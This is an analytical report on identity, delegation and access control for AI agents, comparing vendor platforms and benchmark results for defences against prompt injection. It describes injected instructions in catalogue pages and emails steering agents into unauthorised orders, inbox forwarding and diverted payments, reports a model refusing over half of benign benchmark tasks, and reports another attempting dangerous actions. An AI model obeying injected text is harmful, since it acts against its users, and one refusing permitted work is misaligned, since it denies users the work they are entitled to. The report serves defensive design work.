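Christian Saucier co-chairs a working group at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which promotes identifiers that do not depend on one central provider. In *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors*, he argues that treating an agent as a logged-in user gives it too much, because it receives the person's whole account. It also gives the agent too little, because nobody can recognise it or hold it accountable as itself.

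Saucier's example is a procurement agent, with four roles that a single "user" field would merge:

- The agent is the subject, the entity that the record identifies.
- The company is the controller, with authority over the identity and its keys.
- A department or internal service is the operator, which runs the agent.
- The company, one of its departments or a client is the beneficiary, for whom the agent acts.

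These distinctions have practical uses. A vendor marketplace may need to check that the agent is allowed to request quotes, even if it cannot commit money. The finance system may require a separate authorisation before it pays. Compliance staff may later have to establish what authority the agent had at each step.

A service account has the opposite weakness from a user account. Auth0 points out that the log shows that the account acted but not whose request prompted it. Security staff also can't stop one run of the agent without disabling the account for every run. Auth0 instead proposes giving the agent an identifier distinct from any user or service account, with a description of its type and version and ideally the name of whoever is accountable for it. The agent has its own permissions even when it acts for someone. The record of each delegated action identifies both the agent and whoever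 it acted for, and a dedicated audit trail preserves the chain of delegation.

Agents that serve several people raise a harder problem. South describes agents that work in a shared chat channel or codebase whose members have different permissions. OAuth was designed around one person's authorisation, and South found no widely used protocol for this case. If a finance director and an intern ask questions in the same channel, an agent with the director's access could reveal figures to the intern. Limiting the agent to what everyone in the channel may see would be safer but could make it useless to the director.

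ZITADEL argues that software has long acted on behalf of people. Requests have always come from people, from machine processes with fixed jobs, or from software acting for a person under a limited grant, and OAuth has modelled the last since 2007. ZITADEL describes an agent as this third kind of requester with "the throttle removed". On this view, the agent can have an ordinary service account in the directory, provided no other software shares it. The token can then identify both the agent and the user, as it did for the shop's refund.

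This answers much of the argument. The requester should be recorded with each job, since the requester changes each time. But ZITADEL also requires that every grant to an agent be traceable to a task and to whoever authorised it, and says that standard service-account practice doesn't provide this. A rule that applies to agents but not to other service accounts in effect creates a distinct identity type. ZITADEL's plans also support this distinction. Its next generation will give agents their own schema and authentication methods, and will store each delegation as an object that an administrator can revoke.

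Mixed authority therefore supports a new identity type, although a simple one would be enough. The identity record could include the accountable owner, whether the agent may act alone, and whom it may act for. South expects most companies to start with an "enhanced service account", a workload identity whose token also includes the agent's model, provider and version. Those extra fields would not affect access until an access rule used them.

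### Identity in five parts

OpenAI deals with mixed authority by dividing an agent's identity into several facets instead of relying on one credential. For the invoice agent, the facets might look like this:

| Facet | What it establishes | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Which software is behind the agent and where it came from | The agent's current release, with its model and connectors |
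| Runtime | Which workload is doing the work | One container on the finance server |
| Task | What the agent is to do, and for whom | Process invoice 3317 for an accounts clerk |
| Client | Which program makes the request | The harness around the model |
| Session | Which connection the request belongs to | This morning's access to the payment system |

The task is the main protection against the unwanted renewal because, as OpenAI puts it, "a runtime credential is not task authority." When the clerk makes the request, the system creates a task, often as a token, that is bound to the clerk and the agent's runtime and can state the permitted purpose and scope. To read the purchase order, the agent exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers only that resource and action. It needs another credential to pay the invoice. If it then requests one to renew the subscription, the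 server can compare the request with the task and either refuse it or send it to a manager. This check happens before the agent reaches the payment system, where the vendor and amount would have looked acceptable.

The token helps only if its scope is precise. Subscriptions often renew by invoice, so a task worded as "process this month's invoices" could still cover the renewal. ZITADEL says that in its own design, a stated purpose is only context for the audit trail until someone translates it into resources, actions and a time limit. OpenAI's guide does not explain how to make that translation reliable, and the IETF draft left that step out of scope.

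Separating the task from the runtime also lets security staff end one job without shutting down the agent. OpenAI warns that they may have to both stop the task and revoke the credential, because stopping the task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way.

The guide calls for agents to have distinct identities, which companies must not treat as the same as staff identities, but it also recommends giving agents access through methods suited to workloads and machines. That rules out a username in the staff directory but not an ordinary workload record. Most of the facets already apply to other software, which also has components, running instances and sessions. The important addition is the task, which describes a job rather than a kind of principal. OpenAI sells agents and some of its staff co-wrote the IETF draft, so its preference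 for existing access methods is unsurprising.

### Sub-agents that disappear before the review

Companies commonly review access at fixed intervals, when a manager confirms that each account on a list still needs its permissions. A sub-agent that starts and finishes between reviews will never be on that list. In *Agentic AI breaks zero trust*, Delme Herbert of the vendor Strata Identity imagines an invoice-reconciling agent that passes every zero-trust check, but the logs show that it started sub-agents, gathered sensitive data and left tokens unsecured. Herbert concludes that zero trust must also verify an agent's intent. The scenario doesn't establish that, because Rose and colleagues' tenets call for separate, minimal access to each resource, and a system that let sub-agents inherit their parent's trust had not fully applied them.

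Chains of delegation provide better evidence. South's paper finds that OAuth works well when an agent uses several tools inside one company while the user waits. It may fall short when the agent:

- crosses into another organisation;
- keeps working hours after the user has left;
- passes part of the job to other agents;
- serves several people at once.

South also raises the problem that Sheffer found with workload identity, that a company usually cannot inspect an agent on someone else's machines.

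Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reach similar conclusions in an April survey of about 80 sources. They rated individual standards on how well they meet the needs of agents:

| Standard | Verdict | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE, for workload identity | Available | They identify software but do not set its permissions |
| OAuth 2.0 | Partial | It does not cover delegation over several steps |
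| AIMS, the IETF draft | Partial | Its security section was unfinished |
| Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools | Partial | It leaves identity out of scope |
| A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents | Partial | It has gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent |
| SAML, an older single sign-on standard | Fails | It assumes a person at a browser |

The AIMS rating refers to the first version, from March, which the group has since revised. The survey's most important finding concerns longer delegation chains, such as when an employee instructs agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised which agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth step. Each agent should also pass on fewer permissions than it holds, but this is hard to enforce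 across companies because services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. For example, one company's "manage orders" may or may not include another's "amend delivery".

South describes two ways to narrow permissions along a chain of agents. An agent can ask a central server for a weaker token for each sub-agent, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay at every step. Alternatively, token formats such as Biscuits and Macaroons let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. This suits fast-moving agents but makes revocation difficult, because when the user revokes the first agent's access, there is no immediate way to notify every service that may receive a copy. South suggests capping the number of operations a token allows, to limit the damage if revocation comes late.

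These findings weaken Lombardo's claim that there is no standards gap. OAuth tokens can already nest the names of several actors, as ZITADEL notes, but companies have no common way to verify a chain of actors that extends from one company to another. South's paper recommends existing standards for today's simpler uses, so it does not oppose the IETF's approach. Its acknowledgements also include Aaron Parecki and Nick Steele, who later joined the draft.

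A missing delegation standard is different from a missing identity type. Ordinary cloud software also starts and stops within seconds, and companies cope by letting its credentials expire. Instead of reviewing each sub-agent, they can review the parent agent, checking which sub-agents it may start and the most access it may give them. South mentions an experimental proposal for a new agent record in the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, with owners and group memberships. Deleting the record would signal every connected application to remove the agent. That would help with agents that last for months, but for a sub-agent that exists for forty seconds, creating and deleting records across several applications could take longer than the job.

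Otsuka and colleagues go further and conclude that agent identity needs to be designed from first principles. They argue that, unlike people, agents have no body, often lose their working context, can behave differently given the same input, and have no legal standing. Most of this is also true of a web server. The comparison is a reason not to give agents employee records, but it does little to weaken the case for treating them as ordinary workloads. The survey lists agents and workloads as separate kinds of non-human identity because one agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. That is a reason to record the configuration as well as the running instance, but a field in a workload record could do this.

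### Steered by what it reads

Prompt injection lets an attacker misuse a credential without stealing it, by redirecting the agent that holds it. Otsuka and colleagues call this "puppeteering". Every check on the credential still succeeds, as in the refund example. They say that current methods authenticate the container and not the content. A certificate can show that the right program is connected, but not what the program will do next.

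Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the consequences for zero trust with a manufacturer's procurement agent that reads stock levels, compares quotes and places orders of up to 50,000 rupees. The agent follows an instruction on a vendor's catalogue page and places forty bad orders. Every access is authorised because the agent's identity is valid, its role permits the purchases and its risk score is unremarkable.

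Darapaneni and colleagues define the agent as a zero-trust subject with three properties. It has its own workload identity, with a credential that lasts minutes. Instead of standing permissions, it holds a delegation that names the responsible person, the task, the permitted tools and types of action, the places it may send data, a budget and an expiry time. It can pass on only a subset of its own authority. The definition combines SPIFFE with OAuth. Darapaneni and colleagues justify it by saying that NIST's architecture refers to users and devices, and that an agent is neither. This overstates the break, since Rose and colleagues, who wrote the NIST architecture, already included applications and other non-human entities among its subjects.

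The more original part is an enforcement point between the agent and each tool, with a policy engine that checks where the instruction behind an action came from. If an order came from the buyer, it may proceed or be sent to a person for review, depending on its value and whether it can be reversed. If the instruction came from a page the agent retrieved, the agent may not take any consequential action on its own. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that this rule would have stopped the first bad order.

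Darapaneni and colleagues applied their sample policy to 84 combinations of action, value and instruction source. It allowed the agent to proceed alone in 7, required human review in 42 and blocked the other 35. With half the combinations going to a reviewer, approval fatigue would be a serious risk, as they acknowledge. They also acknowledge that the policy evaluates each action separately and so misses harmful sequences. Their code passed twelve test cases, which shows that it implements the policy but not that it would withstand an attacker.

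The method also depends on labelling each instruction's source correctly. Darapaneni and colleagues say that the agent's runtime knows the source, but concede that an injection that compromised the runtime could falsify the label. Even if the runtime is intact, a language model combines all the text it is given. If the catalogue page merely persuaded the agent that one supplier was the best choice, the resulting order would still appear to follow from the buyer's request.

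People can be steered too, yet nobody proposes a separate identity type for employees who might be deceived. In a case from the same work, an employee at the Hong Kong office of a multinational transferred about HK$200 million in February 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee's own identity was genuine. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend confirming such requests through a separate channel and requiring several people to authorise large transfers.

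An agent's vulnerability differs in degree from that of ordinary software, because an agent may treat any document it opens as a source of instructions, and many copies may fail in the same way. But a hijacked agent's credential would remain valid under a new identity type. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that any credential can prove what an agent intends. The useful defences are limits on the action and a check on where the instruction came from. A distinct type would help only by showing the policy engine which principals need that check. A payroll script does not take instructions from the spreadsheets it reads, so applying the same check to its payments would add work for little benefit.

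### A new record or another silo

Mixed authority gives some support to a distinct type because it affects which fields an agent's record should contain. Steering also gives some support because it calls for a check that most software does not need. Unpredictable needs and short-lived sub-agents call for narrower permissions and better delegation standards, but any workload could use those.

Even if a distinct identity type is justified, it can do harm if every vendor defines its own version. South warns that proprietary agent identity systems would force developers to build the same connection repeatedly and would create several security models, each with its own weaknesses. Saucier sees this happening already. Platforms issue "agent accounts" that remain the platform's property, so an agent working across two platforms has a separate local account on each, often with nothing to link the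 logs. Saucier wants agents to have portable identifiers instead, and insists that this requires disciplined use of existing components and no grand new standard.

Strict entry requirements carry a different risk. Otsuka and colleagues describe a zero-trust system that blocks employees' useful but unregistered agents. Some employees will then move the work to channels that the company neither logs nor controls. This could happen whether the company required a special agent record or an ordinary workload credential. The risk depends on how easily employees can register an agent, and an elaborate new type with many compulsory fields would make registration harder.

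A new type need not be complicated. Auth0 says it aims to extend existing infrastructure, and gives an example in OpenFGA, an open-source engine for access rules. One line declares `agent` as a type alongside `user` and `account`. The rules then allow only a user to own an account, and let an agent read one only while it has an unexpired assignment. The agent can still use the same tokens and credentials as other software. An administrator could set the same expiry on individual service accounts, but might forget to do so on the next one. Once the type exists, the engine rejects any attempt to make an agent the owner of an account, or to assign an agent to an account without an expiry condition.

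## How identity platforms represent agents

Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud and Okta all keep identity records for agents, so each has had to decide what kind of record an agent gets. Companies use Microsoft's Entra directory to manage accounts for staff and applications, and Entra Agent ID extends it to agents. AWS's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, has its own identity component. Google Cloud issues identities to the agents it hosts, while Okta can register agents that run on other companies' platforms.

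Identity platforms differ more in how they describe agent identities than in how they design them. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces "a new, first-class principal type", separate from people and generic service accounts. Microsoft calls agent identities "a distinct object type" but builds them as a subtype of the service principal. A service principal is Entra's usual record for an application and its nearest equivalent to a service account. AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology* defines agent identities as workload identities with extra attributes. SC Media reports that Okta has moved agents into a top-tier identity category, but in Okta's *AI Agent Registrations*, a beta reference for developers, the address for managing agents begins with `workload-principals`.

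| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | AWS AgentCore Identity | Google Cloud agent identity | Okta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of record | Subtype of the service principal | Workload identity with agent attributes | Separate principal type built on SPIFFE | Non-human object in the company directory |
| Credential | None of its own; a shared template holds it | Token issued by AgentCore | Certificate valid for 24 hours | Key or client registered with Okta |
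| User's delegated authority | Token identifies the user as subject and the agent as caller | Token contains both identities | User consents through an "auth manager"; access is attributable to the agent | Agent exchanges the user's sign-in token for an access token |
| Rules specific to agents | Bans on powerful roles and permissions; separate access policies | Optional conditions on calls through AWS's tool servers | Preset basic roles; tokens tied to the agent's certificate by default | Connection records for the resources an agent may use |
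| Owner | Sponsor required, technical owner optional | No owner among AWS's examples of stored details | Identifier contains a project, not a person | Optional; Okta recommends at least two |
| How to stop it | Sponsor, owner or administrator disables it | Administrator deletes the identity or denies access by policy | Administrator denies access by policy; users' grants can be revoked separately | Administrator revokes its grants |

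AWS reuses more of its existing permission system for agents than the other platforms do. AWS says customers wanted agents to work with their existing permissions, but also wanted to treat an agent's requests differently from a developer's. AWS's own Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers therefore label the requests that pass through them by setting the field `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to true. A company can write a rule that lets a developer delete stored files but blocks the deletion when the field is true, even if the agent is using the developer's credentials.

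This label describes a request's route rather than its caller, so an agent that called AWS directly would not have it. AWS notes that servers a company runs itself don't add such labels automatically, so the company's programmers have to write code to add them. If an identity type is defined by having different rules, AWS leaves each customer to decide whether agents are one.

AWS also uses ordinary identity components for delegation. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an agent that sales and finance staff share to look up customer records. The agent's own role cannot read the database. When a salesperson asks a question, the agent presents that person's signed sign-in token and receives credentials that last 15 minutes and open only the sales department's records. A prompt injection could change the agent's query, but the credentials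 still would not open finance records. This method would work just as well for a conventional program. The shared document library has weaker protection because the agent's own code has to apply the department filter.

Google's new principal type is also built largely from workload components. An agent's SPIFFE identifier gives the organisation, project and region that host it. Google Cloud ties the identifier to the agent's lifecycle and, by default, binds the agent's tokens to its certificate. For work on a user's behalf, the auth manager opens a window where the user signs in and gives consent. Google Cloud can attribute each use of that consent to the agent, and the consent can be revoked.

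Okta puts more emphasis on accountability. SC Media compares an agent's owner to the owner of a dog that bites someone. Okta's *Manage AI agents* says each agent has a human owner, but *Add AI agents manually* lists owners as optional and recommends at least two so that an agent always has one. Okta also looks for agents that employees have connected to company applications without approval, and an administrator can register them or revoke their access. Okta's developer documentation describes how an agent acts on a user's behalf through a chain of token exchanges that starts with the user's sign-in token.

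### From blueprint to deletion in Entra

Microsoft has the most extensive agent-only rules of the four. Suppose a company builds an agent that matches supplier invoices to purchase orders and wants one for each of its six regional offices.

If the company treated the program as ordinary software, it would register an application and get one service principal. The principal would sign in with its own certificate or secret, and nobody would have to sponsor it. An agent instead starts with a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials and settings for a class of agents. Microsoft requires the developer to name a sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. A technical owner is optional. The blueprint can then create six agent identities, each with its own sponsor and permissions.

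None of the six agents has a password or certificate. When the agent in the Lyon office needs a token, the blueprint obtains it, and the token and log show the Lyon agent as the caller. The company can renew one credential instead of six, but a thief who steals it can act as all six agents. A software supplier can also use one blueprint for agents at many customers. Datadog Security Labs warns in *Entra Agent ID* (2026) that anyone able to add a credential to that blueprint could reach the agents at every customer. It notes that third-party applications already carry the same risk.

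The agent differs most from a service account at the next step, granting permissions. It may need to read staff profiles to find the right approver for an invoice, and an administrator can allow that. If the developer also requests permission to change every user account, Entra blocks the request, and no administrator can override the block. Microsoft similarly bars agents from roles such as Global Administrator, explaining that many of these powers rest on the assumption of a human administrator "with careful intent". That reason alone doesn't distinguish agents from other software, since a service principal has no intent either. Auth0 offers a better justification, which is that an auditor can read a conventional program's code.

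Microsoft says agents may hold only less privileged roles, but its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which cover a company's email and shared documents. Microsoft has also removed an earlier ban on custom roles, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation with AI-written summaries.

Once the invoice agent is running, the rules that apply to it depend on whose authority it uses. Microsoft records this in the token, using code 11 for an agent identity and 13 for a user account that belongs to an agent.

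| What the agent is doing | Subject of the token | Access policies that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an invoice for a clerk | The clerk, with the agent identified as caller | Policies for the clerk |
| Matching invoices overnight | The agent | Policies for agent identities |
| Writing to suppliers from its own mailbox | The agent's user account | Policies for agents' user accounts |

Microsoft says that agents most commonly act for a signed-in user. In that case, the access policies for people apply instead of those for agent identities. The agent-only bans on permissions still apply, but a rule such as "block high-risk agents" wouldn't affect the clerk's request if the company had set it only for agent identities. The mailbox account needs a separate policy, because neither a policy for all users nor one for agent identities includes it. If the agent reaches the purchasing system with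 a fixed API key, it bypasses Entra, and none of these policies apply.

An investigator looking into a mistaken match will find agents marked separately in the sign-in log. The audit log is less clear because it records the creation of an agent as "add service principal". Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* tells administrators to check the `agentType` field. Microsoft also suggests looking up the object's identifier to see what kind of record it is.

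When the Lyon office closes, the sponsor can disable its agent but needs an owner or administrator to turn it back on. If everyone forgets about the agent, a policy in preview can warn its owners after 60 days without activity, disable it after 90 and delete it after 455. Administrators have to enable this policy. It would help with the problem of abandoned service accounts, though the same timer would also suit other software. In an emergency, administrators can block all agents at once, using separate policies for agent identities, agents' user accounts and people who sign in to agents.

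If the Lyon agent had its own mailbox, its user account stays in the directory after the agent is deleted. The account can't sign in, but Entra doesn't show it as disabled or deleted, and an administrator has to remove it by hand.

Agents and service principals share so much of the same underlying system that access controls have also failed to keep them separate. Microsoft created an Agent ID Administrator role for managing agents, but people with that role could also make themselves owners of ordinary service principals and use those principals' permissions. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft learned of the flaw on 1 March 2026 and fixed it on 9 April. Administrators still can't stop employees from approving outside agents without also stopping them from approving ordinary applications.

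### An agent type in a permission model

OpenFGA, the open-source engine in Auth0's example, checks what an agent may do but doesn't issue the credential that proves the agent's identity. An application sends OpenFGA a name, an action and a resource, and gets back a yes or no. Because the two functions are separate, an agent can sign in as an ordinary workload and still have its own type when the application checks its permissions.

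The engine uses a model that lists the types and the relations each type may have, such as "owner" or "member" of a project. It also uses tuples, which are short records of who has which relation. In the issue-tracking example in OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals*, users and agents may be members of a project, but only users may own one. To have an agent called `triage-bot` sort bug reports, an administrator adds a single tuple that makes the agent a member of the project `alpha`.

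Suppose `triage-bot` tries to read issue 123 in the project `alpha`. The model allows this for anyone who reported the issue, may edit it or may read the project. The bot did not report the issue and can't edit it, but it is a project member and members may read the project, so the engine allows the request. Only the person who reported the issue, a project owner or an administrator of the organisation may delete it. The bot is none of these, so the engine would deny a request to delete the issue.

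A company could get the same two answers by registering the bot as a user and making it a member. As in Auth0's example, the separate agent type guards against mistakes, because an administrator could accidentally make `user:triage-bot` an owner of the project but not `agent:triage-bot`.

The agent type protects only the actions from which the model's designer excluded agents. In this example, agents may report issues, and whoever reports an issue may delete it, so an agent can delete every issue it files. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* recommends membership for an agent's lasting permissions and narrower permissions for each task. When an agent acts for a user, the application can check both the agent's and the user's permissions in one batch and require both to pass. If it checks only the agent's permissions, the agent could fetch something that the user has no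 right to see.

### Technical need and commercial interest

These features took time to build, which suggests that the companies expected a benefit, though not necessarily a security one. A new identity type can also distinguish one product from another, provide something to charge for, or give a sales team a new category.

Microsoft makes Agent ID available to all Entra customers but requires Agent 365 to extend Entra's security features to agents. Agent 365 costs $15 per user a month, or comes with a $99 subscription, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's answers to customers. Microsoft charges for the people associated with agents, such as users, owners, sponsors and managers, rather than for the agents themselves. The compulsory sponsor field, which gives every agent an accountable person, therefore also helps determine whom Microsoft can charge.

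A sponsor would be useful even if the product were free, but because Microsoft charges for it, the licence requirement is weak evidence of what agents technically need. Entra Diff's *Licensing Agent Id* (2026) records that Microsoft replaced its separate Entra licensing options for agents with the Agent 365 requirement in August 2026. Microsoft can make licensing changes like this without changing the agent's record. It also limits some outside management platforms to 250 agents per blueprint but exempts its own, and gives no security reason for the difference.

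Sellers of existing identity products have the opposite incentive. AWS gains if customers can run agents without rebuilding their permissions. Teleport, which already sells access management, offers its product as the identity source for agents on AgentCore. After a user signs in, Teleport issues a token that expires within an hour and attaches it to the agent's requests, so the receiving service can identify the user. Teleport can sell this without agents being a new identity type, although the title of its white paper, *From Zero Trust to Agent Trust*, suggests a new era. Okta can gain whether or not agents are treated as a new type, because it can sell agent features to customers who already use its directory.

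Features that competing companies chose independently are better evidence than any one company's label. All four companies use existing identity methods for at least part of the design, which supports the ordinary-identity camp on credentials. All four also have a way to connect an agent's work with the user behind it, which supports the distinct-type camp on the need to record two sources of authority. The evidence on credentials is weaker because Microsoft, AWS and Google already owned large systems for identifying software and could easily reuse them, whether or not they were the best fit.

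Microsoft's bans on powerful permissions are harder to explain as marketing, because they remove something customers might want and can't pay to restore. But Microsoft could have implemented the bans as a setting on ordinary service principals, and a list of blocked permissions doesn't show how many dangerous grants it has prevented.

Earlier versions of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, registered some agents as ordinary service principals, sometimes with a tag to mark them as AI. Those agents could sign in and do their jobs, but they came under the same policies as every other application. Microsoft began moving Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID in August 2026, and automatic migration followed in September. Agents did not need the new identity type to run, but it added a compulsory sponsor, a shared template and rules that apply to agents as a class.

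### When an agent leaves its home platform

These records work best where one company controls both the agent and the resource. Microsoft says an agent identity can't reach resources outside its own tenant, the part of Entra that belongs to one organisation. If the company wants to offer its invoice agent to a supplier, the supplier's administrator approves the blueprint, which then creates a separate agent identity in the supplier's tenant. The supplier chooses its own sponsor and permissions.

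This arrangement suits a product that many companies install. It doesn't help when the first company's agent has to ask the supplier's system about a missing delivery, because the agent's identity stays within the first company. The shared blueprint also makes the companies dependent on each other. If the developer disables the blueprint everywhere, the supplier's agent may stop working.

AWS's AgentCore uses a token that contains both the agent's and the user's identity. This token works only with AgentCore's own services, so AgentCore exchanges tokens when an agent needs an outside service. In AWS's example, a salesperson asks about opportunities stored in Salesforce, and AgentCore exchanges that person's authenticated identity for a Salesforce token. Salesforce then applies its own sharing rules and returns only the records that the salesperson may see.

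The user's limits still apply after the token exchange, but the agent's identity may be lost. AWS's example sets the "actor token", which could have identified the agent separately, to "None". Salesforce can identify the user and the registered application that made the exchange, but if several agents used the same application, Salesforce's own log might not show which one made the request.

Another option is to give the agent a second identity. In Microsoft's *Google Cloud Agent via Entra + SPIFFE Federation*, a trial validated by April 2026, an agent called `google-budget-reader` ran on Google Cloud and exchanged its Google identity for an Entra agent token without storing a secret. According to Okta's *Secure an Imported Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Agent*, Okta can import an agent from AgentCore, but the new record starts as "Staged". The agent is visible in Okta but can't act on resources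 until a developer sets up a two-step token exchange. In both cases the agent has two records that somebody has to keep consistent, and disabling one doesn't necessarily disable the other.

The Microsoft trial involved two clouds, but it used only one read-only agent, which the same team had set up on both sides. Two separate companies would also have to agree on what the agent may do.

Entra and Auth0 label agents differently in their tokens. Entra marks an agent with the number 11 in a Microsoft-specific field. Okta's Auth0 follows a draft standard that puts the agent in a field called `act` and uses two further fields for each party's entity type. A service that accepts tokens from both must read both formats to apply one rule to all agents. If it reads neither, it can still check the token's signature and permissions, but it will treat the agent like any other application.

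## What tests and incidents show about identity controls

A service that cannot tell an agent from other software can still refuse any request that the agent's token does not permit. Several research groups have measured how well this protects against prompt injection. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark with a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office suite. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instruction. Researchers count how often the attack succeeds and how many "clean" tasks, those without an attack, the agent completes, because limits on the agent can also block useful work.

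### Rules for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules before they reach the tools. Each rule names a tool and may restrict the values the agent passes to it, and a call that matches no rule fails. Writing these rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more.

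Suppose a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. Progent's first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent on Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the rules narrow to allow posts only to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require a new permission to send email. A conventional program detects any such expansion by comparing the new rules with the old ones. Depending on its settings, Progent refuses the expansion, asks a person or accepts it.

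With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. This was in the most permissive setting, which accepts every expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so a reviewer would see far fewer requests than if the agent asked about every step. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools that closely resembled the ones the task needed.

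A later rerun found a larger drop in completed tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), who were testing a rival design of their own, report in *AGENTCAP* that an agent completed 68% of clean tasks under Progent, compared with about 81% without a defence, because the generated rules often rejected legitimate values that the model had not anticipated.

A much simpler limit, AgentDojo's built-in tool filter, also works fairly well. A model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, and the agent cannot use any others. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the filter's results from published logs and finds an attack success rate of 6.5%, with no drop in the tasks completed when there is no attack.

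### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, changes the agent itself. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data but cannot use tools. While the program runs, an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. An instruction hidden in an email may distort a summary of that email, but it cannot add a step to the program.

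*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at "comparable task performance". Later reruns support the security claim more than the performance claim. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 clean tasks.

The security policies account for much of the lost work. In tests reported in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL using Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 5 with them. With each of three other models, it completed 9 to 12 fewer tasks with the policies on. But leaving the policies out can be dangerous. In a rerun reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model with the policy checks off, and none did with them on.

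Even without policies, CaMeL completes fewer tasks because it must commit to a plan before seeing the data, and some tasks turn out to need a step that the plan lacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with five models on the AssetOpsBench benchmark. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5.

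### Successors from 2026

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) reports the cleanest comparison. The agent ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematically proved security properties, and needed a separate permission for each function of a simulated bank or Slack workspace. It held every permission in one setup and only those the task required in the other. The model, the prompt and the list of tools shown to the model stayed the same, so the permissions explain the difference in results.

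Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AGENTCAP issues a new permission for each call. In their banking example, permission to send money works once and expires after 30 seconds. Before issuing it, AGENTCAP checks whether the payee's name appears in the user's request or another trusted source. It refuses the payment if the name comes only from untrusted text.

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) delays decisions that a written policy cannot settle. For example, if an online guide tells a coding agent to install a small script, the script may be harmless or the first step of an attack. Kairos holds the change in a temporary copy while the agent keeps working. If the script later tries to send out a secret key, Kairos blocks the transfer, and a language model or a person can then reject the script as well.

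| Limit | Successful attacks, without and with the limit | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| CaMeL without policies, average of five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer, on AssetOpsBench |
| seL4 permissions, GPT-4o mini | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 3.1 points fewer |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points fewer |
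| Kairos | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |

The results in the table can't be used to rank the designs, because the tests used different models and selections of tasks. Alhindi's test had only 37 clean tasks, so the ten-point drop could be due to chance. Alhindi also took each task's permissions from the benchmark's solution, whereas a real administrator has to guess what the agent will need.

Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version of Kairos that refused everything its policy did not explicitly allow. It completed only 42.7% of clean tasks and was not measurably safer. An organisation that applied "no access by default" this strictly would lose about half of the agent's work.

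Newer models resist AgentDojo's attacks better on their own. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added limit. Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5% of them, but it also refused 52 of 97 tasks that contained no attack. Permissions still matter for these models. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested eight other scenarios based on a study of attacks on live agents, and GPT-5.5 attempted the dangerous action in four. Kodathala's gateway allowed those actions only for the agent's owner, and it blocked all of the attempts.

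### Attacks that stay within the agent's permissions

Every attack that still succeeded under Alhindi's narrow permissions used only functions that the user's task required. About half sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The kernel blocked 73% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the other 27% required only the task's permissions.

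Rules about values can stop some of these. Kodathala gave the simulated bank a list of known payees, and the gateway blocked all seven harmful calls that two models made. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced completion of clean tasks from 100% to 80%. Such a list also doesn't ensure that money goes to the right known payee. *NOMOS* (2026), a test of rules compiled from written policies, found that some injected instructions diverted payments to other known payees.

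Checking where the payee's name came from is stricter, but it can fail when the user tells the agent to rely on an untrusted document. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever a bill says and an attacker has altered the bill, the agent follows the user's instruction by paying the altered bill. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was a payment directed by a document. CaMeL's designers had excluded such cases from its threat model.

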